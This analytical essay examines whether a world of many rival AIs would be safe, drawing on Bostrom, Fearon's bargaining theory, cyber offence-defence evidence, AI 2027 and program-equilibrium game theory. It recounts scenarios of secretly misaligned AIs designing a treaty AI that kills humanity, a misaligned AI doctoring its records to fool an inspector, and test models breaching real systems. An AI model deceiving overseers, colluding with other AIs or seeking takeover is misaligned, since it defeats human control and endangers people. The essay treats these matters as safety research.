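A world in this condition has three features. Its states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. It has no dependable way of solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And its people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defined devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

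He illustrated a black ball by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have such weapons. If they had been easy to make, the number of people willing to use one would have mattered a great deal. Even if only one person in a million were willing, that would be 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

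The more damage a weapon does, the harder it must be to make if civilisation is to stay safe. Bostrom considered a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If it is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a germ that can kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably collapse within a few years. Hundreds of groups would have to succeed with the bomb to cause as much devastation as one group could with the germ.

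Counting AIs may understate the danger, because each AI can give many people the same abilities. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking tests in which both novices and technically skilled people found the harder challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. It reports that people with no expertise can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents. If ten AIs each did whatever their users asked, the number of potential attackers would be closer to the number of users than to ten.

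A singleton would help with some of Bostrom's vulnerabilities more than others. It could disarm rival states that were tempted to strike first. It could also restrain large numbers of people who each do a little harm for their own benefit, such as polluters, or owners who copy digital workers without regard to the effect on other people's digital workers. But some technologies might carry a danger that nobody notices, and even a well-coordinated world government could miss it. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. If they had made a comparable mistake earlier, when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and if the atmosphere had been flammable, nobody would have survived.

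Bostrom thought that a general ability to survive black balls would require far more effective policing and global governance, including worldwide surveillance in real time if the danger came from individuals. In principle, each state could police its own territory without a singleton. But if a single release anywhere would be fatal, every state would have to succeed. If each of 200 states had a 99 per cent chance of stopping every would-be attacker on its territory, the chance that all would succeed would be only 13 per cent. A singleton could do better if it enforced a higher standard everywhere, but a gap in its policing could then affect the whole world.

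Less drastic measures could also reduce the number of people able to start a disaster. Laboratories buy machines that assemble DNA to order. Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored companies could make the DNA for them instead, and that staff in some types of laboratory could undergo background checks. Such measures only work if the dangerous technology depends on something governments can restrict, so they would do little against a weapon made of common materials such as glass and batteries.

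### Whether defence can win

Computer security provides the best current evidence on the offence-defence balance, because attackers and defenders are both already using AI. Attackers are traditionally thought to have the advantage because, as CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) puts it, defenders have to secure vast systems, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, drawing on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, noted that this may change as both sides invest more. If each side finds only one flaw in a program, they have probably found different flaws, and the attacker can get in, but if each side finds almost all of them, few are left for the attacker.

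A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *f*, and the defender independently finds and fixes each one with the same probability. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender has not fixed, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *f*))¹⁰⁰.

The attack succeeds 63 per cent of the time when *f* is 0.01 and is practically certain to succeed when *f* is 0.5. Its success rate falls back to 63 per cent when *f* is 0.99, and to under 10 per cent when *f* is 0.999. Better AI on both sides therefore favours attackers for a long time before it favours defenders. But this assumes that defenders fix everything they find. If they fixed only half, the attack would almost always succeed even when *f* was 0.999.

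The evidence from 2026 suggests that fixing software flaws is now harder than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic wrote that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that, by the company's own count, it had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects by 22 May and knew of patches for 97, or about 6 per cent. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, or 0.8 per cent of all the findings. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached the software's maintainers.

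A security patch can help attackers because it shows them what was wrong with the old version. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, November 2026) describes a system that did this with no human involved. Anyone who is slow to install a patch is then an easier target than they were before its release.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an explanation by Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, of why defenders find it harder than attackers to automate their work. An attacker's software gets a clear signal of whether it has broken in. A defender often can't tell whether a precaution worked, and has to apply it to a live system that people depend on. A bad patch can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack, so a person has to consider each change and take responsibility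 for it.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also forecasts that attackers will gain more in the near term, but is more optimistic about the longer term. Defenders can see their whole network, which attackers usually can't. AI could use that knowledge to look for flaws, patch them and watch for intruders continuously, which would give defenders an advantage that attackers would find hard to copy. In the simple model, the defender's *f* would rise above the attacker's.

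Others think AI already favours defence. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argued that attack depends on deception and defence on detection, and that AI is much better at detection. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, and only a few succeeded. The group relied almost entirely on publicly available tools, which a well-equipped defender can recognise. Maschmeyer expected large organisations to become harder to attack, while small ones that couldn't afford good defences would suffer more.

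Part of the argument Maschmeyer made in April already looks weaker. Maschmeyer assumed that AI is poor at producing original attacks, which is hard to reconcile with a system that writes working exploits by itself. But Maschmeyer also made the forecast conditional on faster patching, and the figures from Glasswing show why that condition matters. In late September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. About a week later, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

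For now, cyberattackers seem to be faster than defenders, but most successful attacks harm one organisation and leave the rest of the world able to respond. If AIs could do no worse than this, the world might survive several misaligned ones. We can't assume the same about biological attacks. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but we would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. The number of AIs that must be safe could therefore be low for one technology and high for another, and a misaligned AI could choose whichever technology is easiest to attack with.

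### AIs that fail together

The calculations so far have treated each AI's alignment as independent of the others'. Bostrom objected that many AIs might be copies of one template, or slight modifications of it, and so contain the same flaw. Ten exact copies would all be aligned or all be misaligned. If the template has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that the world is safe is also 90 per cent, whether safety requires one aligned AI, six or ten.

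Ten copies of one AI are less safe than ten independent AIs if only a majority has to be aligned, because the chance of safety falls from 99.8 to 90 per cent. If all ten have to be aligned, the copies are safer, and the chance rises from 35 to 90 per cent. Variety among AIs is therefore useful only where the world can survive a few bad ones. Where one bad AI is enough to cause a disaster, each new design adds another way to fail, and it would be safer to copy the best one.

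Adding more AIs reduces the risk from their separate flaws, but not the risk from a flaw they all share. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all the AIs share a fatal flaw, perhaps because every developer relied on the same training method. The chance of safety could then never exceed 95 per cent, however many AIs people built.

AIs from rival companies could share flaws even if they share no code, because the companies hire from the same pool of researchers, draw on the same research papers and train on much of the same text. Their alignment methods will therefore probably work for most of the AIs or fail for most of them. This makes it less likely that exactly one AI in ten would be friendly, as in the thought experiment about humanity's advocates. A 10 per cent chance of alignment might instead mean a 10 per cent chance that nearly all the AIs are aligned. If so, having many AIs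 would offer little extra protection.

Something similar may have happened in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests. According to Martin, most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. If each company had an independent 10 per cent chance of such an incident, the chance of all four having one would be one in 10,000. The incidents are only weak evidence of a shared flaw in the models, because the companies ran similar tests and may have made similar mistakes setting them up. But a shared mistake in testing could be just as dangerous for anyone relying on one company's AI to contain another's.

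Governments are already planning to have AIs check other AIs. Britain's proposed Cyber Shield would use "red" agents to look for weaknesses in computer systems and "blue" agents to defend against them. Computer Weekly reported that the two would work together, possibly without human intervention. If both were built on the same model, the red agents might overlook the same weaknesses as the blue ones. Using different models would reduce that risk but would require trusting more than one model.

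Bostrom considered whether a single developer should create all the AIs if having many does improve safety. That developer could make them equally capable, which matters because the majority in the table is a majority of power, not number. If one AI is stronger than the other nine combined, safety depends almost entirely on that AI. However, AIs from one developer would probably be more alike and more likely to fail together. Publishing AI research openly would bring in more developers, but they might all build on the same published code, so Bostrom thought its effect on diversity was unclear.

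Disaster is also possible even if each AI is safe on its own. Bostrom's example was the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another and to human traders. Advanced AIs could interact in more complicated ways and might pick up bad behaviour from one another, so even the 35 per cent in the table's first row may be too high.

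### Safe from each other

The offence-defence balance also affects how many AIs there are likely to be. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, many AIs survive only if they can defend themselves in time. This seems reassuring, because a world with many AIs is more likely to exist where defence is strong, which is also where a few misaligned AIs do the least harm.

But AIs and humans are vulnerable to different things. A microbe could kill most people without infecting the data centres, power supply or software copies that an AI needs to protect. Ten AIs could therefore be secure against one another while each was able to wipe out humanity. Aligned AIs would try to prevent that, but they would have to defend eight billion people as well as their own machines, while a misaligned AI would have to defend only its machines.

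This is why Bostrom's comparison with other hominid species matters. Rivalry among early modern humans kept each of them in check, but it didn't save the Neanderthals, because hardly anybody was competing on their behalf. The comparison applies best to a world where almost no AI is aligned. Unlike the Neanderthals, who didn't design *Homo sapiens*, people are designing AIs and trying to make them care about humans.

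His other comparison, with the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, fits a mixed population of AIs better. During the Thirty Years' War, from 1618 to 1648, the armies of stronger powers fought across the small German states, and some regions lost more than half their people. Yet hundreds of these states survived the war, and many lasted until Napoleon's time, partly because the great powers didn't want one another to have them. Humans living among rival AIs might survive for a similar reason, but they might also suffer as badly as the people of those states did.

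Bostrom also pointed out that one AI or coalition might end the balance of power by making a breakthrough that gave it a decisive strategic advantage. If the chance of this were 2 per cent a year, the balance would have about a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. AIs that saw a rival's breakthrough coming would also have a reason to attack before it arrived.

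## Two AI powers bargaining while their strength shifts

An AI that attacks a rival to prevent a breakthrough takes a large risk and destroys things that both could have used. The rival could instead promise it a share of the gains. War always leaves less to divide, so some settlement should suit both sides better than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why states so often fail to reach one.

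Fearon imagined two states that can keep 100 dollars if they agree on how to split it. If they go to war instead, each pays 20 dollars and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and war costs A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between

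*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

The range of deals that both sides would prefer to war is as wide as the total value that fighting would destroy. The two sides have room for a deal as long as fighting would destroy something of value and neither side seeks risk for its own sake.

Some familiar explanations of war therefore explain very little. The lack of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose to when a deal would leave both better off. Expecting to gain from war compared with the status quo doesn't explain that choice either, since both sides could still gain more from a deal. Fearon set aside irrational leaders, whose biases make them neglect the losses war causes, and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Advanced AIs might be less biased than human leaders, but a misaligned AI could be just as indifferent to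 what people lose in a war.

### How bargains fail

Fearon found three explanations that hold up in theory: private information, indivisible stakes and commitment problems.

Private information matters because each side may overrate its chances. If both states in the example were sure of winning, each would expect 80 dollars from war, and no split of 100 dollars could satisfy both. Rational opponents who knew the same facts would agree on the odds, so each must know something that the other doesn't. They can't settle the disagreement by telling each other what they know, because both have a reason to exaggerate their strength. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan knew how good its untested army was and where the Russians were weak, but Russia would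 have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. AI powers could face the same difficulty. An AI could prove that it can break into a rival's systems by revealing the flaw it would use, but the rival would then fix the flaw.

Indivisible stakes are prizes that nobody can share, such as a throne. Becoming the singleton seems to be another example, since there can be only one. Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can usually offer money or concessions on other issues, and even Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) concludes that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them can't be held to it later. If A would win a war for the throne with probability 0.6, both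 sides would do better to draw lots at those odds than to fight, but the loser of the draw could fight anyway.

Fearon illustrated one kind of commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Suppose the prize is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and whoever strikes first wins 65 per cent of the time. Each side then needs a share of at least 0.55 to prefer peace to striking first, and the two shares add up to 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth.

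Fearon thought such extreme cases were rare. European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first in July 1914, but they had been living at peace with the same weapons until then. A smaller first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable deals without eliminating it. Some offensive technologies could even widen the range. If a weapon makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, but doesn't favour whoever moves first, cautious powers have more to fear from war and more reason to settle.

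### When one side is getting stronger

The commitment problem that matters most for AI arises when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of five periods. A would win a war now with probability 0.6, but B is growing stronger, so from the second period on A's probability of winning would be only 0.2. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 and the winner takes the whole prize from then on.

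If A attacks at once, it can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.9, and B can expect 0.4 × 5 − 0.1 = 1.9. If A waits, B could get 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 = 3.1 by fighting in the second period, so B will not settle for less. That leaves A at most 0.9 from the last four periods. Even if B gives A the whole prize in the first period, A gets at most 1.9 in total.

| | A's total | B's total | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
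| War now | 2.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Peace without a binding deal | at most 1.9 | at least 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Binding split | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

A therefore attacks, although a binding split would be better for both. Neither side has misjudged anything or kept any secrets. Fearon stressed that the declining power attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later. He saw something like this in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thought this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he didn't think it caused the war by itself.

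Powell gave a general test for this kind of failure. War follows if the rising side's gain in what it could take by force exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting. Here B's gain is 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2, which exceeds the 0.2 saved by not fighting. A's chance of winning could fall from 0.6 to as low as 0.45 without causing a war.

Whether a loss of power leads to war depends on its speed as well as its size. A sudden fall in A's chance to 0.2 leads to war, but suppose it falls in three steps, from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.2. B could then let A have the whole prize for two periods, 0.55 in the third and 0.2 in each of the last two. A would get 2.95 in total, and neither side would gain by attacking at any point.

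B could also limit its growth. If it stopped when A's chance of winning a war had fallen to 0.5, A could get as much as 3.1 from peace and would have no need to attack. B could get up to 2.1, which is more than it can expect from war. Fearon noted that rising states can have an incentive to give away or limit their new strength for this reason, and that in classical European diplomacy a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains. Limiting growth works only if A can see that B has stopped.

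Powell described a different route to war, in which keeping the peace costs more than fighting. Suppose the balance of power never changes, but each side must spend 0.03 each period on weapons to deter the other. Over five periods they would spend a total of 0.3, more than the 0.2 a war would cost. If the winner of a war could stop arming, no split of the prize would be better for both sides than fighting. An arms race between AI powers could therefore lead to war even if neither gained on the other, unless they found a way to disarm together.

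### What advanced AI would change

AI could make shifts in power larger and faster. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a fictional Chinese company is only two months behind its American rival in August 2027. But its AIs speed up research tenfold, while the American company's speed it up twenty-five-fold, so the gap will probably widen. Both governments conclude that a small lead in AI will soon become a critical military one. Chinese diplomats raise the idea of an arms control treaty with the Americans, without success, while the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres.

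Later in the scenario, China offers unprecedented concessions, but the American company's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. The worked example shows why a rising power might think this way. If B refuses the binding split, it gets at least 3.1 if A does nothing and 1.9 if A attacks. Refusing is the better choice unless B is at least 92 per cent sure that A will attack. A might be ready to fight and still fail to convince B in time. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to this competition and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems but also private information.

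War could become more or less damaging. In the example, A would hold back if the damage to each side exceeded 0.6, six times the assumed amount. Nuclear weapons may deter wars between great powers in this way. An AI with backup copies on several continents might have less to lose than a country full of people, and a side that fights with drones might lose fewer lives. But AI could also produce weapons that leave the winner with very little.

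Better verification would help most with deals like B's offer to stop growing. By itself, it would not prevent the war in the original example, where A already knows everything and attacks because of what it knows. To prevent that war, A must be able to confirm that B is keeping a promise and to respond if B breaks it. Inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily, but it is harder to tell what its machines are doing.

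AIs might inspect each other more thoroughly than people could, but an AI under inspection could also be better at hiding things. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a fictional variation on *AI 2027* with more competitors, the US government has an aligned AI and a misaligned one examine each other for a week. The misaligned AI has already altered its own records, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in the other's, so the human experts can't tell for certain which to believe. The scenario illustrates a real difficulty with relying on an AI inspector that is less capable than the AI it inspects.

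### From war with humans to war between AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the bargaining theory to argue that humans and AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours might well fight, even if both sides acted rationally. The main argument rests on three dangers: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of natural limits once fighting starts. These dangers apply to war between AIs to different degrees.

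Many of the reasons to expect disagreement would remain. No one knows how to turn an AI's test scores into its odds of winning a war, and there are no earlier AI wars to learn from. Even developers don't fully understand how their systems work or how they would behave in a new situation. But Goldstein also expected people to be overconfident, because many can't imagine an AI as an opponent that they would have to bargain with. Two AIs would be less likely to make that mistake about each other. If they had similar training, they would be likely to share flaws, but they might also weigh evidence in similar ways and agree more readily about the odds, which could make them less likely to fight.

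Goldstein expected AIs to gain on humans because developers keep using more data and computing power, because new abilities can appear suddenly, and because AIs may improve themselves. Shifts in power can also make war between two AIs more likely, but only their relative strength matters. If both double their abilities every month, the odds of war between them may hardly change. The danger is that one suddenly pulls ahead, and since either might, each has a reason to fear the other.

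Goldstein added that some bargains themselves change the balance of power. If humans and AIs were negotiating over whether the AIs could improve themselves, any human concession would make the AIs stronger and better able to demand more. Fearon gave the example of Finland in 1939, which refused to give Stalin a few small islands partly because it didn't trust him not to use them to press for more. A deal over computer chips could fail for the same reason. But Fearon found that this leads to war only if the smallest possible concession causes a sudden jump in power. AI powers could hand over chips a few thousand at a time, but they could not divide up a single algorithm that made every chip ten times as useful.

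Once a war has started, the two sides may still be able to limit it. Goldstein illustrated this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show it too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies find such limits by looking for conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Limits are easier to keep if both sides have something similar to protect. Human armies can spare each other's cities, but an AI may have no cities or civilians for its enemy to spare.

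Two AIs would have more in common. Each would own data centres and power stations, and they could agree not to attack each other's. But that agreement might do little for humans, because neither AI would necessarily care about people. Goldstein pointed out that data centres may be in cities, where an attack on the machines would also kill many residents. To protect the residents, at least one of the AIs would have to value them enough to bargain for them.

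Some of Goldstein's remedies would help here too, especially better measurement of what AIs can do and a cap on how fast they improve. But the paper also suggests building AIs with very different designs to make it hard for them to unite against humanity. These differences could also make it harder for the AIs to keep the peace with each other, so designers may have to decide which danger is worse.

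### A treaty run by a new AI

The binding split in the worked example needs some means of enforcement. The two powers might show each other the code that will make their decisions, or they might build an enforcer together. *AI 2027* describes how the two sides could design a new superintelligence that either pursues a compromise between their interests or always obeys their treaty. They would then gradually replace their own AIs with it, each watching the other do the same.

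If one side breaks the treaty after 30 per cent of its machines have been replaced with treaty-obeying ones, it has to fight those machines as well as all of its rival's. Once most of its machines obey the treaty, they will search for any data centres it has hidden. According to *AI 2027*, neither side would then need to trust the other. This is convincing for the later stages, but when only 1 per cent of the machines obey the treaty, they do little to deter cheating, and peace still depends on the old balance of power. Replacing the machines in many small, matched steps would help, because neither side would face a sudden loss of power.

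In the scenario, America and China adopt this plan in 2029 and call the new AI Consensus-1. Their leaders believe it will benefit both countries and everyone else. But both countries' AIs are secretly misaligned, and they have designed Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between themselves. The two AIs solve Fearon's puzzle and avoid a war, but humans have no part in the bargain. *AI 2027* ends with Consensus-1 killing almost everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories.

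*AI 2027* accepts that nobody can yet build an AI that reliably pursues a treaty, but expects this to become easy once people know how to align superintelligences. Without that knowledge, people could not tell a good Consensus-1 from a bad one. Even if they had it and the result was good for humans, the world might no longer be multipolar. Consensus-1 meets Bostrom's definition of a singleton because it has no rival and can enforce its will everywhere.

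In the variation with more competitors, the bargain turns out better for humans because one of the three AIs is aligned. The two misaligned AIs think they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, but they are willing to start a war with biological weapons to try. The aligned AI keeps Earth and a quarter of space for the United States and its allies and gives the other two the rest. In Fearon's terms, a side that would suffer more from war will accept a smaller share. If space were all that was at stake, giving up three quarters of it to opponents with a 10 per cent chance of winning would make sense only if the aligned AI considered the harm from war equal to at least 65 per cent of the value of all of space. Caring about people makes an AI easier to threaten, so a world with one good AI and two ruthless ones might stay at peace largely on the ruthless ones' terms.

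Even then, the treaty needs special chips that can run only Consensus-1, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the treaty's members shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the cables that would let the remaining chips train new models. The economy suffers badly, and the agreement could collapse at any time. The data centres reopen gradually once auditors have tamper-resistant devices to confirm that no server is training a new model.

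### Serving two sides that disagree about the facts

A jointly built AI also needs a rule for how much weight to give each side. The economist John Harsanyi proved that fixed weights, such as equal weight for America and China, work if both sides agree about how likely different outcomes are. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that fixed weights fail when the two sides disagree about those likelihoods.

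Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the bet, but a robot that gives each person's preferences a fixed weight can't carry it out, because the colour doesn't change how much either of them wants the cake.

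To get the best result by both sides' own estimates, the robot has to change its priorities as it learns. After it makes an observation *o*, each side's weight should be proportional to

*w* × *P*(*o*),

where *w* is the weight that side started with and *P*(*o*) is the probability it gave to that observation in advance. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. When the robot sees a red cake, their weights change to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 20, so Alice gets it all.

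An AI that served two great powers in this way could end up serving only one of them. If America gave each of three developments a 90 per cent chance, China gave each 10 per cent, and both treated the three as independent, America's weight would grow to 729 times China's if all three happened. Both governments would have welcomed the arrangement at the start because each expected to win the bets, but China would now have a strong reason to break the treaty. The commitment problem would return unless the AI could restrain a power that had lost almost everything. The powers could limit how far the weights can move, but they would give up some of the gains they expected from betting.

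Critch and Russell also assume that each side knows what the other believes. In a real negotiation, a government might lie about its forecasts to get better odds, much as it might lie about its army.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival powers might keep the peace without a shared enforcer if each could wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They argued that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They thought AI powers were already in this position because such sabotage was relatively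 easy. Their strategy also included keeping dangerous AI away from rogue groups and strengthening each state's own economy and armed forces.

Suppose B's growing strength in the worked example came from a single AI project, which A could wreck in the first period at a loss of 0.05 to each side. A's chance of winning would stay at 0.6, and the two could settle on about 2.95 for A and 1.95 for B, which is better for both than war. If the threat alone made B give up the project, they could have the full 3.0 and 2.0, and the threat would serve the same purpose as a binding treaty without requiring a singleton.

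Critics of the idea have doubted whether states would detect a dangerous project in time. Rivals can see a missile silo or a nuclear test from a distance, but a decisive advance in AI might be a new algorithm running in an ordinary data centre. If sabotage left B only 0.05 worse off, as in the example, B would do better to build in secret unless A had at least a 96 per cent chance of catching it. If the punishment were harsher, and B expected to end up with only 1.0 when caught, a 52 per cent chance would be enough to deter it.

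But harsh punishments are dangerous when detection is unreliable. Suppose one large AI project in a hundred is a bid for dominance, and spies judge each project correctly 95 per cent of the time. About 84 per cent of their alarms would then be false. A state that quietly disrupted the wrong project could probably avoid a war, but one that bombed the wrong data centre might not. The best answer to this objection is that sabotage can start small. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating sabotage, from cyberattacks and tampering with models up to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. A state could use the mild methods on weak evidence and keep the drastic ones for clear cases. Defenders can also point out that the largest projects still need huge data centres and many staff, which are harder to hide than an algorithm. However, the calculation for B shows that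 mild sabotage deters only if detection is almost certain.

The other main objection is that red lines are hard to draw. A state that threatens sabotage has to say what would provoke it, or its rivals won't know where to stop. AI improves gradually, with few of the conspicuous lines that Schelling thought enemies needed, so a rival could keep advancing without ever taking a step that seemed worth a crisis. States could choose an artificial line, such as a limit on the computing power used for training, but they would have to keep revising it as better algorithms achieved more with the same chips. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* recommends that states announce their thresholds early, because this is safer than waiting until a crisis is near. It also proposes giving every participating nation the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI development anywhere in the world. Having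 more nations watching would make secret projects harder to hide, but it would also make false alarms more likely, because any of them could raise one.

This kind of deterrence also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, because a state that could block its rival's missiles would no longer fear retaliation. AI powers might have to agree to keep their data centres out of deep underground sites, or to leave some of them open to attack in other ways. Strong defences would help aligned AIs contain a misaligned one, but they could also make war between AI powers more likely by protecting the projects that rivals fear most.

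If the threats worked, they would keep AI capabilities low everywhere, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes. For as long as every power believed the threats, conquest by one AI power would be less likely, but the world would also wait longer for the wealth that advanced AI could create.

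## Agents that can read each other's code

AI powers might let each other read the code that will make their decisions instead of threatening sabotage. Human governments can't do this. A government can promise not to attack and then change its mind, but a rival could check whether a program's code rules out an attack. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied what such agents could achieve without anyone to enforce their agreements. Reading each other's code can make cooperation stable where it would otherwise collapse, but it can also help agents commit themselves to a disastrous course.

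### Cooperating with an exact copy

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

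In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player can gain by changing only their own program. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates it with a program called CliqueBot, which compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

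If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets 0 at best. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate in a single encounter, even if no court would punish defection and they will never deal with each other again.

But CliqueBot cooperates with almost no other programs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Two companies that wrote the same program independently would almost certainly get 0 each. They could add a list of approved partners, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs to include.

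### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

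Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the search for a proof might seem to go round in circles and end in mutual defection. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If a proof of *P* exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. This follows directly from their code, so the proof system can prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true.
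2. Löb's theorem says that whenever a proof system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
3. A proof of *P* therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The 2016 paper extends Löb's theorem to programs that only check proofs up to a certain length, as any real program must. Two FairBots with a high enough limit still cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

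The result depends heavily on what the program has to prove. A more trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. When two of these meet, a proof that they will defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also settled an open problem by showing that when the trusting program meets FairBot, the trusting program cooperates and FairBot defects. Two designers who both wanted cooperation could thus get opposite results from programs that differ only in whether they need proof to cooperate or proof to defect.

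FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the extra point. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate, so an AI that cooperated with everyone would do badly among PrudentBots.

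### Running the other program

FairBot relies on proofs, but Cooper and colleagues noted that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Running the network to see what it does is easier, but if two programs each begin by running the other, neither will ever finish.

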